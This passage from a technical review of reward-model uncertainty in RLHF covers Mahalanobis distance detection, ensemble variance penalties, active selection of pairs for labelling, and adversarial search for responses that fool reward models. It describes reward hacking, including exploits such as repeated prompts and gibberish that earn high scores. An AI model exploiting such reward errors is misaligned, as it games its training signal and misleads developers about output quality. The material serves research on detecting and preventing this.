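If $z$ becomes ten times as large, so do $r$ and $u$, and their ratio stays the same, as in the linear model. The matrix $H$ measures how much the training pairs varied in each direction. Suppose that $H$ starts at 1 in every direction and that 10,000 training pairs each differ by one unit along the same direction. Moving 10 units in that direction raises the uncertainty from zero to only about 0.1, while moving 10 units in a direction that no training pair covered raises it to 10.

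This method flags features that the training data left untested, but it remains confident when a response has far too much of a familiar feature. It scored highest in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* tested, but those tests used a standard benchmark, not responses from a policy trained on the reward.

### Does distance reveal shared mistakes?

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested distance on responses from trained policies. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a small representation. Training encourages it to keep information that helps to predict people's choices and discard the rest. They measured how far each new response lay from those of the policy before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance:

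$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation of the earlier responses, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A change counts for more in directions where the earlier responses varied little. For example, if two features vary independently, one usually by 0.1 and the other by 2, a change of 1 adds a distance of 10 in the first but only 0.5 in the second.

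GPT-4 labelled the responses that showed common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses lay much further out in the representation than normal ones. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in an ordinary reward model. Distance is therefore useful only if the representation separates bad responses from good ones, and a developer cannot assume that an existing reward model's representation does.

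They also used the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The table shows GPT-4's judgments of the resulting assistants, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts: win / tie / loss | Harmful prompts: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against the ensemble | 49% / 36% / 15% | 54% / 34% / 12% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against the ensemble | 51% / 36% / 14% | 57% / 32% / 11% |
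| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28% / 48% / 24% | 39% / 45% / 16% |

Most of the advantage over the ensemble remained without the distance penalty, so it came from the compressed representation. The penalty made little difference on helpfulness prompts and a clearer difference on harmful prompts. GPT-4 produced both the reward-hacking labels and the verdicts, so any systematic errors in its judgments would affect both results.

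A reward ensemble can also disagree more about responses that are closer to its training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with DPO at several strengths of the setting that keeps a policy close to its starting point. As the setting became stronger, the policies' responses moved steadily closer to the average of a sample of the ensemble's training examples, but the ensemble's uncertainty about them steadily increased. The paper suggests that this happens because the responses vary little and the ensemble disagrees in the narrow region they occupy.

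The reported rank correlations with the setting were −1.00 for distance and 1.00 for uncertainty. As the setting increased, distance consistently fell and uncertainty rose, but rank correlations don't measure the size of these changes. Distance from an average is also a crude measure of familiarity. If half the training responses are very short and half are very long, a medium-length response is close to the average but unlike any of the examples.

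Even a good measure of distance from the training data doesn't show whether an unusual response is wrong. Suppose the training data contains only long proofs, and a policy finds a correct three-line proof. That proof may be as far from the data as a three-line answer that skips the argument, and someone would still have to read both to find out which is right.

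## What happens when disagreement is used to penalise rewards or choose pairs for labelling?

Lowering the reward for responses that ensemble members disagree about protects a policy from errors that one or two members make, but not from errors they all share. Choosing pairs to label because the members disagree about them has not reliably beaten choosing pairs at random. Methods that look for large differences in quality, or for bad responses with high scores, have done better.

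### What a wrong ranking costs

When a reward model picks the worse of two responses, the loss is the difference in their true quality. If two birthday poems are worth 1.05 and 1.00, picking the worse one loses 0.05, however often the ensemble members disagree. If every member overrates a response worth −1 and ranks it above one worth 1.2, the loss is 2.2 even though they all agree. Reinforcement learning adds to that loss because a policy that learns to exploit a shared error repeats it on many prompts.

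Misranking a low-margin pair does little harm only if the responses really are similar in quality. The two solutions to 17 × 24 described earlier may get almost equal scores even though one of them is wrong.

The table shows three invented cases in which five members score two responses. In all three, training has fixed the offsets. One common penalty subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean.

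| Case | Response | Members' scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | A | 1.4, 0.8, 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Near-tie | B | 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| One member wrong | A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| One member wrong | B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| All members wrong | A | 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.94 | −1.00 |
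| All members wrong | B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

On the near-tie, the penalty switches the choice from A to B, which loses 0.05. When one member overrates A, the same switch gains 0.7. When all the members overrate A, the penalty lowers A's score by only 0.06, and A still scores higher than B.

The penalty also lowers the score of a response that one member underrates. If four members correctly give a response 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1 and the penalised score is −1.

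### An early test with a synthetic judge

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. Paying people to judge so many responses would have cost too much, so they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences instead. With this model, they labelled response pairs for 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models (7 million to 1.3 billion parameters each) on these labels, then used the larger model to score the responses that the ensembles favoured. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels.

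The study compared three ways to combine the members' scores. The first takes the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance:

$$\text{reward} = \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{variance}$$

Choosing the best of 12,500 responses with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models, rather than a single one, raised the judge's score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules avoided it.

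A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the judge preferred an ensemble's result to a single reward model's, with 25% of labels reversed and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Reward model size | Method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best of 12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Best of 12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
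| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging the reward models' scores, without a penalty for disagreement, produced most of the gain when choosing the best of many responses. Penalising the variance of the scores mattered more in reinforcement learning, where it added about 7 to 8 points and kept the policy away from responses the reward models disagreed on. With noisy labels, the variance on the policy's responses grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean score, but only about 20% with the penalty.

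Penalising disagreement didn't prevent overoptimisation by itself in reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a second penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, this second penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and that weight noticeably hurt performance. With the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

In one published example, a policy trained with the variance penalty still made a factual error. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long, repetitive paragraph about what a major hub the airport is. The policy trained with the penalty repeated itself less, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles to the south. If none of the small reward models had learned where the airport is, there was no reason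 for them to disagree about the answer.

### Why results on human data were less favourable

The synthetic judge provided both the training labels and the final scores, so any bias it had counted as correct. This made shared errors hard to detect, as the oracle did in Gleave and Irving's test.

The label noise also suited ensembles. The labels were reversed at random, so they contained no false rule for every member to learn. Each reward model trained for five epochs, long enough to memorise some wrong labels, and the seed could affect how strongly each member did so. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members. People's mistakes often follow a pattern that every member can learn, such as a preference for longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, found that such shared errors survived even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds. These explanations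 are plausible, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and models.

No choice of penalty in this family would solve the problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is member $i$'s score, and $\beta$ controls how much weight the rule gives to low scores. The result approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. But if every member gives a response the same score, the formula returns that score for any $\beta$.

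The formula also shows when the variance penalty is too harsh. In the invented example with one wrong member, response A has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula scores it 0.72, while the variance penalty scores it −0.5, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimated from five members is uncertain by about 71%.

Other methods use the variance differently. Banerjee and colleagues penalise a policy more heavily for changing the probability of a response when the ensemble's variance is high. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 in the usual way, and the first group's true rewards, as measured by another reward model, varied less. In theory, the best policy under this rule depends on each response's reward divided by its variance. The rule would therefore raise the probability of a bad response especially strongly if all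 the members overrated it by the same amount.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers rewards where an ensemble disagrees or annotators disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments with artificial annotators. It assumes that large reward errors occur only where at least one kind of disagreement is high, which is false when the ensemble members and annotators all share an error.

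### Which pairs are worth labelling?

A developer choosing pairs to label looks for uncertainty instead of avoiding it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main aim is to reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly.

Choosing pairs whose mean probability is closest to one half targets total uncertainty instead, so near-ties such as the two birthday poems can use up the whole labelling budget. Even after a thousand labels on similar pairs, the best prediction is still 0.5, so the unlabelled ones stay at the top of the list.

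Choosing pairs by the spread of the members' probabilities is meant to fix this, but neither rule did significantly better than random choice in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view of near-ties and argues that they are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. The linear model from the previous section helps to reconcile the two positions. If $\Delta$ is the difference in features between two responses and $m$ is their margin, the information that one label gives about the feature weights is

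$$\sigma'(m)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The first factor is largest at a margin of zero, so it favours near-ties. The second depends on how much the responses differ. Two nearly identical answers tie because $\Delta$ is tiny, so labelling them adds almost no information. A long, vague answer and a short, precise one may tie because their strengths cancel out. Labelling that pair shows how people weigh length against precision, which is useful if the model hasn't already learned this.

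Even a sensible selection rule may gain little when the starting model is strong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a rule based on uncertainty and reward margins with random choice, and notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive in that case.

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge during reinforcement learning. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model and uses its answers immediately to train the policy. A response that the reward model confidently overrates would never reach the stronger model.

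### Large gaps beat disputed pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared rules for choosing which responses to label. For each prompt, 30 language models generated responses, and an ensemble of small output networks on a frozen reward model estimated each response's reward and uncertainty. A rule then selected two responses, and a language model from Alibaba judged which was better. For each rule, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new assistant on the resulting pairs.

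The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, in percentage points. The assistant's gain is the average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is on RewardBench 2. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and the last column is the average difference between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Assistant's gain | Reward model's gain | Gap in judge's scores |
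|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible preference probabilities | 1.6 | 29.7 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 | 0.27 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible lead of one over the other | 12.0 | 33.9 | 2.59 |

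InfoMax chooses pairs by uncertainty alone. Its reward model beat the one trained on random pairs by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant, but its assistant was clearly worse.

One reason may be that InfoMax still prioritises pairs with mean margins near zero. Suppose the plausible margins for a pair lie within 1 of the mean. At a mean of 0, the preference probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, but at a mean of 3 it ranges only from 0.88 to 0.98. The pair with a mean of 0 gets over four times the priority, although the uncertainty about the margin is the same.

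Of the five rules, the two that selected for large gaps produced the best assistants, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Their advantage for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated the selection with five seeds, the reward models gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the gain from the single random run in the table. The assistants gained 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice as much as with random pairs. Some settings may have differed between the two tests.

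The researchers examined what each rule selected. InfoMax often chose responses from smaller, older language models, whose quality was erratic, and the judge gave the two responses in InfoMax's pairs fairly similar scores. But this analysis used the judge's scores rather than human votes, so it cannot show whether people would have found the pairs ambiguous. It also does not identify mislabelled pairs, though some labels were probably wrong, since the judge agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time on a separate benchmark.

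### Searching for bad responses with high scores

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* goes directly after expensive errors. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, the language model's reward is

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

as long as $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary responses. The search for disputed pairs by Formenti and colleagues had no such condition on the score. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, which make a low second score matter much more than a high first one. In a test with two reward models trained with different seeds, setting $\lambda$ to 1 reduced the success rate from 93% to 16%. With equal weights, a good response can earn a high reward if both models like it and one likes it much more.

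Human annotators confirmed that the responses found by the search were worse than ordinary ones in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs for three leading reward models, even though the reward model had scored them higher. These responses were unusual and mostly bad rather than ambiguous. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The second reward model used in each test was a different model, not another seed.

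Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each labelled as rejected and paired with an ordinary response labelled as chosen. Nobody checks these labels individually. If the training pairs resembled those the annotators saw, up to a fifth of the labels could be wrong or arbitrary.

Retraining on the extra pairs raised RewardBench accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but a policy trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined. Errors on strange responses hardly affect accuracy on ordinary pairs, but they matter a lot once a policy starts producing such responses. The whole process took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse.

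The search cannot find errors that the two reward models share. With $\lambda = 10$, a bad response gets a reward of 12 if the first model scores it 2 and the second scores it −1. If both score it 2, its reward is −18, so training steers the search away from it.
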